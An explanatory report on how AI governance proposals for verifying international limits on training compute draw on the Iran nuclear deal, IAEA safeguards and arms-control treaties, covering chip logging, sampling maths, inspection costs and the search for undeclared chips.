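# How AI governance researchers use the Iran nuclear deal in proposals to verify compute limits

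## What the Iran deal required and how AI papers cite it

Iran reached the nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extra inspections, and the other parties lifted sanctions in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked Iran's compliance. It inspects nuclear sites around the world and reports to its own board and to the UN Security Council. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Iran's compliance then eroded, and military strikes followed in 2025 and 2026.

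AI governance researchers study this history to learn how rival states could verify an agreement to limit the training of large AI models when neither side trusts the other's reports. Some cite the Iran deal, while others argue from the IAEA's general system or from the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. The difference matters because Iran accepted several obligations that the general system does not impose.

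### Enrichment and ordinary safeguards

About 0.7 per cent of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need a few per cent, and a bomb needs around 90 per cent. Enrichment plants raise the share with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so that the heavier, unwanted atoms drift outward. A plant links many centrifuges into groups called cascades. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that an operator who can make fuel this way can rearrange the same centrifuges to make bomb material.

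Most of the atoms that must be removed to enrich uranium to 90% are already gone at 3.67%, the level of reactor fuel. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium and loses none of the seven useful ones. It must remove about 809 of the other 993 to reach 3.67%, but only about 183 more to reach 90%. This is why inspectors count stocks of reactor fuel so carefully.

Ordinary IAEA safeguards start from a state's own declaration. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear material. Each state reports its nuclear facilities, except for mines, mills and some waste sites, and keeps accounts of the material inside. Inspectors check these accounts by counting and weighing containers, using radiation detectors and sending samples to laboratories. They take quick, rough measurements of many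 containers to detect large thefts from a few, and precise measurements of a random sample to detect small thefts from many. They also use seals and cameras so that they don't have to measure everything again on the next visit.

The IAEA measures nuclear material against a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one weapon. That is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. Inspectors usually visit every one, three or twelve months depending on the material, which is in principle often enough to notice a loss before anyone could finish a bomb. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these safeguards.

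Inspections were weakest at detecting facilities that a state had never reported. In the early 1990s, Iraq came close to building a weapon in secret plants while inspectors were visiting its declared ones. Governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that more than half of the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states have since adopted. A state that accepts it must also report its mines and mills, its centrifuge workshops and any nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit those places at 24 hours' notice.

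IAEA inspectors can also ask to visit almost any other location in the country to swipe surfaces for uranium particles. They must start with samples there, and may look further only if the results don't resolve the question. A state that cannot let them in must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them another way. These powers are still much stronger than those in the older agreements, under which the IAEA can call a "special inspection" of a suspect site but rarely does.

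### The terms Iran accepted

The deal's main text is attached to *Resolution 2231* (2015), in which the UN Security Council endorsed the deal. Most of the numbers are in *Annex I*, the technical annex, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) publishes. Unless the table gives another starting point, the periods run from Implementation Day, when the IAEA confirmed Iran's first steps and sanctions relief began.

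| Subject | What Iran accepted | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | No more than 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Enriched stock | No more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years |
| Natanz enrichment plant | No more than 5,060 centrifuges of the IR-1 type | 10 years |
| Fordow enrichment plant | No enrichment and no nuclear material; no more than 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges left in place | 15 years |
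| Centrifuge production | IAEA surveillance of key parts and of the machines that make them | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitoring of all output and purchases | 25 years |
| Procurement channel | Advance approval of nuclear-related purchases from abroad | 10 years from Adoption Day, which came at most 90 days after the UN endorsement |
| Disputed access | A decision and its execution within 24 days of a request | 15 years |
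| Additional Protocol | Provisional application, then ratification | No end date |

The stockpile cap left Iran well short of a bomb's worth of material. Uranium makes up about two thirds of the weight of uranium hexafluoride, so 300 kg of the compound enriched to 3.67% holds roughly 7.4 kg of uranium-235. That is a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. Baker reports that critics think the IAEA's quantities are too high, perhaps by a factor of eight, but even with that correction the permitted stock would fall slightly short of a significant quantity. Iran had to dilute any surplus or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. It also had to store its surplus centrifuges in a hall at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring, and could remove them only to replace broken ones.

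The long-lasting terms on centrifuge parts and ore concentrate were aimed at secret enrichment plants. Such a plant needs machines and raw material, and ordinary safeguards don't track either one from its source. Iran agreed to give the IAEA an inventory of every rotor tube (the spinning cylinder of a centrifuge) and every bellows (a flexible joint in the rotor), including those inside finished machines. Inspectors could count and number these parts and monitor the equipment that made new ones. They could also check that all ore concentrate, whether Iran produced it or bought it, went to a declared conversion plant. Baker describes this as monitoring of mines and mills, though the obligation in the annex applies to the concentrate, which mills produce.

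The procurement channel required a seller's government to get approval before a company sold Iran an item on either of two international control lists, one of nuclear goods and one of dual-use goods. The government sent the Security Council a proposal that named the buyer and the place of use, with an end-use certificate signed by the Iranian authorities. A working group of Iran and the six powers had 20 working days to recommend approval or rejection, or 30 if a member asked for more time. Any member could block the sale by objecting, unless two members referred the proposal to the Joint Commission, the committee of the deal's eight participants, and the commission approved it by consensus. A favourable recommendation took effect unless the Council voted to reject it within five working days. After delivery, IAEA inspectors could visit the places where Iran used the nuclear goods, and the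 exporting state could check on the dual-use goods. Apart from some exemptions, chiefly for light-water reactors, buying a listed item outside the channel was itself a breach, so nobody had to prove what Iran wanted it for.

The deal set deadlines for resolving disputes over access to suspected undeclared sites. The IAEA first asked Iran to explain its activities there, and this stage had no deadline. Once the IAEA requested access in writing, it and Iran had 14 days to settle the matter. If they failed, the Joint Commission had 7 days to advise on what Iran must do, and Iran had 3 days to do it. The commission needed five of its eight votes to decide, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. In the Security Council, Russia or China could have vetoed such a decision.

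Both the deal and the resolution state that the deal's provisions "should not be considered as setting precedents for any other State". This clause keeps governments from treating Iran's concessions as a new legal standard under the NPT, and it does not stop anyone from studying how the inspections worked. But a negotiator who asked for similar access to data centres could not claim that the world had already accepted the principle.

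### What a compute limit is, and why chips invite the comparison

A compute limit bans training runs above a set number of FLOP, or requires approval for them. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip, and a run's total FLOP measures its size. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) estimates that the largest runs in 2024 used about 10²⁵ FLOP. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concedes that total compute is a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

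The proposed limits differ by orders of magnitude. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures, and separates outright bans from thresholds above which a developer must have a licence or be monitored. Scher's ban is the lowest, starting at 10²⁴ FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues would start theirs at 10²⁵, and Miotti and Aguirre at 10²⁷. The thresholds for licensing or monitoring range from 10²² to 10²⁵.

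Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, assumes that one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, a year-long training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy about 32 chips and one of 10²⁷ FLOP about 32,000, so the smaller run would be much harder for an inspector to find.

Researchers compare AI chips to uranium because both are scarce, physical and dual-use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that both require heavy investment, can be counted, and come through a supply chain with a few chokepoints. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a large training cluster is an industrial installation that needs power and cooling, but the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. Baker considers the chip supply chain much more concentrated than uranium's, which makes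 the AI inspector's job easier. But chips emit no radiation and leave no telltale particles, so there is no obvious equivalent of the swipe test, which makes it so hard to remove the evidence from undeclared nuclear sites.

Shavit compares chips with centrifuges instead, which is physically the better match. Just as a centrifuge can produce fuel or bomb material depending on how long it runs and in what arrangement, a chip can train a harmless or a dangerous model depending on the code and data. Inspectors can measure enriched uranium months later to learn what someone did to it. But a chip looks the same after a forbidden run as it did before, so counting chips cannot by itself show that a state kept to a compute limit. Shavit therefore proposes having the chips log traces of their own work.

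### Which papers cite the deal

Baker's April 2023 report discusses the Iran agreement in part of an appendix, since the main text covers formal treaties and the JCPOA was not one. Baker concludes that the deal's unusual measures were mostly standard monitoring, applied more often or at more kinds of site, with one new mechanism, the procurement channel. Hibbs and Persbo (2015) made a similar point in *Verification in Iran* three weeks after the deal was concluded, writing that much of the IAEA's work under it would be "virtually identical" to what the agency had long done in the country.

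That seems right about technique, since seals, cameras and item counts were all familiar. But Baker's list omits one procedure, the 24-day timetable, and the Additional Protocol contains nothing like a deadline backed by a majority vote. The omission does little harm to Baker's wider argument that AI verification could, with preparation, be reduced to difficulties that nuclear inspectors have already managed. That argument rests on the record of ordinary safeguards, the Additional Protocol and the US-Russian treaties, and would stand without the Iran deal.

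Shavit's March 2023 paper doesn't mention Iran or the JCPOA in its body or reference list. It uses the NPT and the IAEA as evidence that states can police a dual-use technology without giving up its benefits. It uses the START treaties, which cut US and Russian long-range nuclear arms, as evidence that a great power will admit a rival's inspectors when it gains the same right in return.

Later writers who mention the deal seldom do so for its verification terms. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, covers the deal under non-compliance in its entry on the IAEA. It describes the deal as a response to Iran's secret programme, and the American withdrawal as undermining that response. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage uses the deal to explain breakout time, the interval between deciding to build a weapon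 and having one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists the IAEA's web page on monitoring in Iran among its references.

Other proposals draw on the wider system of nuclear controls. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows the IAEA's test that a declaration be both correct and complete. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an inspection agency and an agreement to keep the best chips from states that don't join. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, mentions nuclear arms limits alongside ozone and climate agreements.

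| Work | What it cites | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | NPT, IAEA, START | To show that states can verify limits on a dual-use technology |
| Baker | IAEA safeguards, US-Russian treaties, test bans; the Iran deal in an appendix | To judge whether AI verification is feasible |
| *Governing dual-use technologies* | IAEA, START and others; the Iran deal as a case of non-compliance | To draw lessons for AI institutions |
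| *Verification methods for international AI agreements* | Nuclear security and arms control agreements | To find precedents for ten verification methods |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | IAEA web page on monitoring in Iran | Reference for a proposed "pause button" |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | IAEA, arms control treaties | To build a framework for checking declarations |
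| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | IAEA, NPT | To design an AI agency and a chip agreement |
| Brundage | The Iran deal, IAEA | To apply breakout time to AI |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Nuclear non-proliferation, chemical weapons inspections | To test the analogy between chips and nuclear material |
| Gan | Nuclear arms limits in general | To show that rivals can reach agreements |

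## Checking the chips a country declares

Proposals for checking AI chips borrow the three steps of the IAEA's inspections in Iran and elsewhere: the state's declaration, checks on a random sample, and seals and cameras between visits. A detailed declaration is useful even when it is false, because it is easier to disprove than a vague one. In Baker's example, if Russia reports how many missiles it keeps at each base, a visit to one base can show that the report is wrong. An inspector who has only a national total would need to know about many of the bases to disprove it. Shipping papers similarly contradicted Syria's claim to the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms. The papers listed the purpose as acid filtration.

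Random sampling works because the state doesn't know which containers inspectors will pick. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion. Seals and cameras reduce the need for full inventories, which can take ten inspectors one to two weeks at a large plant and usually require the plant to shut down.

Baker sketches how this would apply to chips. A state would give an international body the location and serial number of every advanced AI chip on its territory. Inspectors would choose serial numbers at random, ask the data centre to produce those chips, and check them for tampering. Data centres would have to keep new chips for a minimum period, so that an operator could not always claim that a requested chip had just left. Cameras would record between visits.

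### Logs of what a chip has trained

Counting chips doesn't show what they computed, so Shavit's design has each chip keep a record of its work. While a model trains, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) sit in the chips' memory, with a large model split across many chips. At random moments, each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would pause the work, copy the chip's weights to the owner's storage and compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the copied file. Anyone with the file can check that it matches the hash, but nobody can rebuild the file from the hash or, in practice, find a different file that matches. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to. The timing is random because an owner who knew it could load fake weights just beforehand.

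A fragment of a model reveals little by itself, so the owner must also keep a training transcript. This contains the code and settings, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved during training. The owner gives inspectors hashes of these files but keeps the files themselves.

An inspector picks a chip at random, confirms its serial number, reads the hashes of model weights in its log and checks it for tampering. The inspection can happen at the data centre, or the owner can remove the storage and send the chip to a neutral site. For every logged hash, the owner must name a training transcript that would have produced those weights. The two sides test the claim by re-running short stretches of the training on computers that both trust. They start from one checkpoint, repeat the recorded steps, and see whether they arrive close to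 the next checkpoint and to the logged weights. They can't expect an exact match, because small hardware errors make even identical runs give different results. Once a transcript passes, inspectors can calculate the run's total FLOP from it.

An owner might hide a run above the limit by reporting it as several shorter ones, each starting where the last one stopped. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that inspectors can regenerate. The owner could also log a hash of the data and settings before training begins, which makes it much harder to invent a transcript afterwards. But that safeguard is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training that generates much of its data during the run.

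Two weaknesses remain. The re-running test builds on "proof of learning", a technique for proving who trained a model, and researchers have found ways to fool the original version. Shavit leaves open the problem of designing a version that would withstand a determined state. Owners also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, which the firmware can't easily distinguish from training. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips at first, and the guarantee would cover only those that the owner lets inspectors monitor. This is a large loophole in a compute limit, because a state could do its forbidden training on the exempt chips.

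### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip that logged a snapshot during the forbidden run. Shavit calculates how many they must sample in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aTC)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] · (Tₘ / T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | About 19,000 |
| p | Chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
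| H | Size of a large run, in FLOP | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 2.6 × 10²⁰, three times an H100 |
| C | Chips in the stock | 10 million |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| T | Length of the training run, in days | 30 |
| Tₘ | Length of the monitoring period, in days | 30 |

A run of this size needs H/(aT), or about 1,270 chips, for 30 days. A chip that logs a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95% chance of logging at least one during the run. Each chip that inspectors pick from the 10 million therefore has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of holding a snapshot from the run, and they need to pick about 19,000 for a 90% chance of catching it. Repeating this every 30 days comes to about 232,000 chips a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, which gives 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

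The example treats all the world's chips as one stock because a government could make several companies contribute a few chips each to a shared run. Using fewer chips for longer would help a cheat very little. Shavit finds that even a run 100 times longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because inspectors get more rounds of sampling. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

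The guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H FLOP, because a snapshot from the first H FLOP could come from a run that the owner stopped at H. A government that wants 90% detection at the limit must set H to half the limit and inspect twice as many chips. The 232 inspectors only examine chips, so someone else has to re-run the transcripts.

When the forbidden run uses a small share of the stock, the formula simplifies to roughly 885 × aC/H chips to inspect a year, using the example's values for p, f and Tₘ. The ratio aC/H is the number of runs of size H that the whole stock could complete in a day, which is 262 in the example. Doubling the world's computing power or halving H doubles the number of chips to inspect. That number is the same whether the computing power comes from many slow chips or fewer fast ones.

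Shavit assumes a stock equivalent to 30 million H100s. Estimates cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* put Nvidia's H100 shipments at 0.5 million in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. The world total in 2026 is larger because it includes newer chips and those from other makers, but it is uncertain, so the table below applies the formula to a range of stocks.

| Stock, in H100 equivalents | Inspectors if H is 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
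|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 760 | 76 | 8 | 1 |
| 30 million | 2,300 | 230 | 23 | 2 |
| 100 million | 7,600 | 760 | 76 | 8 |

The number of inspectors needed depends more on the choice of limit than on the exact size of the chip stock. Miotti and Aguirre's ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would need a handful of inspectors, while Scher's at 10²⁴ would need many times as many as the IAEA has.

### Baker's cost estimates

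Baker compares the burden of chip inspections with that of IAEA inspections in three ways. Two involve gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

| Yearly burden | IAEA | AI chips | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | About 2,900 | 100 to 1,000 large data centres to visit, plus chip factories | Data centre numbers from around 2020; only some hold advanced AI chips |
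| Items examined | 25,000 seals and about 140,000 other items | 58,000 to 580,000 chips | 2.5 billion chips in the world; a violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year; 90% detection |
| Lost output, as a share of gross world product | 0.002% | 0.006% | Nuclear plants lose two days a year; AI chips produce the whole of world output; a violation takes 10,000 chips for a year; each check idles 100 chips for a day |

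For the second measure, Baker divides the number of items by gross world product, reasoning that a world with billions of AI chips would be rich enough to inspect them. Baker concludes that the direct costs would be either lower than the IAEA's or "roughly similar", meaning less than ten times as large, but calls the inputs extremely rough.

Some of the assumptions, such as the 2.5 billion chips, are deliberately pessimistic, but the assumed size of a violation is not. 10,000 chips running for a year at the speed of an H100 perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 30 times the run in Shavit's example. With Baker's stock of chips and a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would have to examine about 18 million chips a year. The estimate therefore supports cheap inspection only for very large runs. It also leaves out the cost of building logging into chips, pausing them for snapshots and re-running transcripts.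 Shavit gives no total for these costs but notes that owners would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

### Falling compute requirements

Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium needed for a bomb, so the 300 kg cap would have kept Iran's stock below that amount for as long as the limit lasted. No similar minimum is known for the compute needed to train an AI model with a dangerous capability. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer FLOP, so a limit that blocks a dangerous capability today may permit it a few years later.

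Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would require more inspectors. Suppose the FLOP needed for some capability halve every year while the world's computing power doubles. The ratio aC/H then quadruples annually, and Shavit's estimate of 232 inspectors rises to about 930 after one year and 3,700 after two. Eventually, a training run for that capability becomes small enough to do on hardware outside the system, such as gaming graphics cards or older chips that cannot keep secure logs.

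A limit that rises with the world's computing power avoids this problem because the ratio stays the same. Such a limit would suit a rule requiring approval for the very largest runs, but not one meant to keep everyone from having a particular capability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly considers it probably unworkable to hold back a given capability indefinitely, and would use verification to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others catch up. States that needed longer could restrict chip production or large experiments on new algorithms, which the paper describes as costly. MIRI also counts faster algorithmic progress among the core difficulties, and expects that states will have to revise which chips they monitor.

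### Evidence from uranium and from chips

Inspectors can measure enrichment directly from a uranium sample, but a chip's log is written by its firmware, and the owner, who has had the chip all along, could have tampered with it. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat the firmware's protections. The design relies on inspectors noticing the tampering afterwards, since most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide.

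Past failures of hardware security give reasons to doubt that this is enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker wrote in 2025 with four co-authors, gives the example of a graduate student who used a laptop to break a highly certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable products in 2024. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself once a chip has left the factory, and the paper puts the price of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion.

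In response, it proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself. They apply to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The first layer uses security features inside the chips, as Shavit's proposal does. The second uses network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips. In the third, inspectors attach sensors that record data such as power use. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

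The sensor layer comes closest to nuclear accounting. Inspectors would estimate how much computing a data centre had done and subtract the jobs that the owner declared. If the chips used more power than those jobs needed, or the jobs ran suspiciously slowly, something undeclared may have been running too. The owner would still have to prove that the declared jobs were genuine, so the proposal adds a re-running test like the one Shavit describes. A state could also hide a small share of its computing within the measurements' margin of error. As algorithms improve, that share would become more useful to a cheating state, so the method best suits the early years of an agreement.

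The verification layers that depend on people need no new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, and anyone working on a project that large could reveal a violation. But a government could confine a secret project to a few trusted people, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over engineering work.

### Protecting model secrets

States let IAEA inspectors and cameras near centrifuges whose designs they wanted to keep secret. They escorted the inspectors, and the cameras sent no live pictures out of the building. In 1998 the IAEA reported no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970. Inspections under the New START treaty also protected secrets, because American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on a missile under a soft cover that hid the warheads' technical details.

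In each case inspectors could answer their question without learning the secret. For example, they could measure the uranium that came out of a centrifuge without looking inside it. An AI inspector has a harder job, because the evidence that a training run was legal consists of the model's weights, data and code, which the owner wants to protect. Hashes of these files only partly solve this problem, because someone eventually has to test the files themselves.

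The six-layer proposal would do this in a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides guard. The inspecting side supplies the machines and secures them against tampering. The owner controls the room around them, blocks wires and radio signals, and checks people as they leave. The owner can then bring in large amounts of secret data, and only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" comes out. A second option is Confidential Computing, a chip feature that decrypts data only for a program that both sides have approved. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, but a test among willing partners reveals little about how well it would resist a hostile state.

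Inspectors who visit data centres would have escorts, as nuclear inspectors do. The inspectors' sensors and taps could contain hidden spying equipment, so under the proposal, both sides would agree on a simple, open design, take apart a random sample of the devices and restrict what the rest can transmit.

These arrangements work best when inspectors know all their questions in advance. Inspectors who find something odd will want to follow up, and each intermediate answer reveals a little more about the model. The paper suggests capping how much information inspectors receive, or physically isolating volunteers who see more. It also considers AI auditors, whose memory the two sides could wipe afterwards, but does not predict when they will be reliable enough.

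Much of the technical equipment does not yet exist in a form that would withstand a state trying to cheat:

| Layer | What it would do | What still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Sign records of the code and data that each chip ran | Ways to find weights and data that the owner has disguised; ways to check that a finished chip matches its published design; stronger security hardware |
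| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with the declared job | Suitable taps; software to analyse the traffic; trusted clusters |
| Sensors | Compare power use with the declared job | Tests for faked transcripts; models of how much power a job should need; tamper-proof server cases |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence | Obtain disclosures or leaks from people involved | Little new technology, but their effectiveness is unclear |

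According to the paper, most of these technical problems were receiving little or no research in early 2025. MIRI wrote in 2026 that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres almost immediately, but that existing chip security would not stop a well-resourced attacker. If an agreement came soon, inspectors could therefore verify the location of declared chips long before they could verify what the chips had trained.

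## Finding chips and data centres that are not declared

An accurate count of declared chips doesn't help if a state trains a forbidden model in a data centre it never reported. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem in Iran, which built its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in secret. AI governance papers give conflicting accounts of how such sites were discovered, and the answer affects how much an AI inspectorate could expect to find by itself.

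### Who found Iran's secret sites

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes a "pause button" for large training runs, says that the IAEA's inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images have "repeatedly detected violations". Its first example is Iran's undeclared enrichment and plutonium work in the early 2000s. But Baker reviewed the same history and concluded that the IAEA usually learned of secret sites from national intelligence agencies.

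The record supports Baker on how secret facilities are discovered. Baker found no country where the IAEA's routine work was the main reason it began investigating one. Tips led the agency to the first two undeclared facilities in Iran. Baker finds a compelling case that US intelligence told the IAEA about them first, although an Iranian dissident group usually gets the credit. Iran told the IAEA about Fordow shortly before Western governments announced it, reportedly only because it had learned that their spies knew. Tips also prompted the investigations of secret sites in Syria and North Korea. The IAEA investigated Iraq under special powers that the Security Council had granted after the 1991 Gulf War.

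The "pause button" paper's other example, North Korea, is stronger. The IAEA's first inspections there showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared, and ordinary safeguards are good at catching such errors in declarations.

In Iran, the IAEA confirmed suspicions with evidence that other governments could believe. Laboratory results are harder for a state to dismiss as disinformation than a tip from a rival. After the United States left the deal, and while Iran was still applying the Additional Protocol, inspectors used their access rights to take samples at three suspected sites. They found particles of processed uranium at all three, and Iran struggled to explain them. Iran also told the agency that nothing had happened at one location during a certain period, but commercial satellite images contradicted this.

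Baker's cases come almost entirely from countries without an Additional Protocol, so they provide little evidence of what the IAEA could find with its full powers. But they suggest that an AI inspectorate would need tips from intelligence agencies. In an agreement between the United States and China, the agencies best able to provide tips would work for the two main parties, and each side would have reason to distrust the other's tips.

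### A secret plant needs a secret supply

The Iran deal put ore concentrate, centrifuge parts and foreign purchases under monitoring. To run a hidden plant, Iran would therefore also have needed a hidden source of uranium and a hidden workshop or smuggling route, each of which would have given intelligence agencies another chance to notice.

The procurement channel is the part of this arrangement that would transfer most directly to chips. Intelligence agencies normally watch nuclear trade through informants, intercepted shipments and information from allies, and then have to work out what a suspicious purchase is for. The channel's approval rule made that last step unnecessary. An equivalent rule for AI would require a state to get approval before importing AI chips or the machines that make them, to name the data centre where it would use them, and to let inspectors check that they had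 arrived.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes something similar but models it on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of governments coordinate export controls on dual-use goods. Sellers would need a licence for each export, buyers would have quotas, and inspectors would visit the largest buyers. A separate register would cover the goods needed to make chips, including lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), their lenses and lasers, specialised gases, and equipment for making high-bandwidth memory.

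The comparison with Iran's procurement channel is weaker in two respects. First, the channel restricted one importing country, whereas the states that matter most to a compute limit also design, make or sell chips. They would have to judge one another's purchases and their own. Second, import approval has no effect on chips that a country makes for itself, so an AI agreement would also have to monitor chip factories, as inspectors monitored centrifuge workshops under the Iran deal.

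Undeclared chips would be easier to find because chip-making is concentrated. Baker notes that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern factories. A secret factory would need machines and materials from a small number of suppliers, and inspectors could check those suppliers' sales. This advantage could shrink if more countries learn to make the machines themselves.

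### Following a chip from factory to destruction

Baker's appendix on chip accounting describes how inspectors could track every advanced AI chip from manufacture to destruction. Baker presents it as a demonstration that nuclear verification methods could work for chips, not as a policy proposal. States would register their chips and report their chip-making machines. They could keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, or briefly in transit between them. Baker drew the methods from IAEA safeguards and the US-Soviet treaties, but each stage has a rough counterpart in the Iran deal.

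| Stage | How inspectors would check it | Nearest counterpart in the Iran deal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Counters on chip-making machines; records of materials bought; monitored exits | Surveillance of the workshops that made centrifuge parts |
| Registration | A unique identifier for every chip, reported to an international body | Numbered rotor tubes and bellows |
| Transit | Cameras, GPS devices and security for vehicles; random checks after arrival | Following ore concentrate to a declared conversion plant |
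| Data centre | Random checks of serial numbers; searches for unreported chips; cameras | Inspections at Natanz |
| Destruction | Inspectors or cameras on site, or a waiting period until the chips are obsolete | Monitored storage of surplus centrifuges |

The factory stage needs the most checks, because a state could under-report what its declared machines produce, hide extra machines in a declared factory, or build a secret factory. Counters on the machines would help detect under-reporting. To find hidden machines, inspectors would compare the building with its floor plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants during and after construction. They would look for secret factories using satellites, suppliers' sales records and challenge inspections, which they can demand at almost any suspicious location.

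Monitoring factory exits comes from the US-Soviet treaties. Each side had about 30 monitors living beside a missile plant in the other country, where they watched the fence and inspected anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. The New START treaty of 2010 dropped the practice, reportedly because it cost a lot and wasn't very useful. Exit monitoring would probably work less well for chips, since a person can carry one out in a bag. The production counters would therefore have to be reliable.

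At data centres, inspectors would also look for chips that the operator had not reported. They would count the chips in server rooms, check the serial numbers of some of them, and visit rooms that supposedly contained none. Other inspectors would watch the exits so that nobody could move chips out during the visit.

Baker counts at least five layers of defence against a serious attempt to use many chips at undeclared sites. At least two would catch the chips on their way there, at least two more would catch them after they arrived, and informants are a further layer. The argument that the layers leave no gaps is that a chip at an undeclared site was either made in secret or moved from a declared place, and inspectors would be looking for both. However, this reasoning only works for chips made after the register begins, because someone who bought a chip years earlier may never have declared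 it. The layers may also share a weakness, such as a falsified register, that would defeat several of them at once.

### Chips sold before the register

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) address these older chips in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty, written at MIRI, would create a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

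Under the draft, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed Shavit assumes, they would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rule fits the ban fairly well. But they would pass 10²² FLOP in about a week, so the coalition could not rely on chip monitoring alone to catch every run that needed approval.

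Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reports, power data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. The coalition would then bring the chips together in monitored facilities, where inspectors would have continuing physical access. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because some owners would refuse, and because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. They also doubt that remote checks can replace a search, since an owner whose location is unknown could decline to install the software they require.

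One objection is that chip production is growing so quickly that older chips will soon be a negligible share of the total. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose a register accounted for 99% of 2 million H100s, roughly the upper estimate of Nvidia's shipments in 2024. If a state gathered the missing 20,000 in one place, they could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, which is 600 times the draft's limit but below a limit of 10²⁷. A government that wants a low limit therefore needs a far more complete register than one that wants to restrict only the largest runs.

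The IAEA faced a smaller version of this problem when it had to check Iran's existing inventory of centrifuge parts. Those parts belonged to a single national programme, while AI chips are spread among companies, universities and governments around the world. Scher and colleagues want to start early partly because they think large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet.

The draft also cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years about two chips could do the work of 16, and inspectors could not realistically search for clusters that small. The draft therefore restricts research on AI algorithms as well as training.

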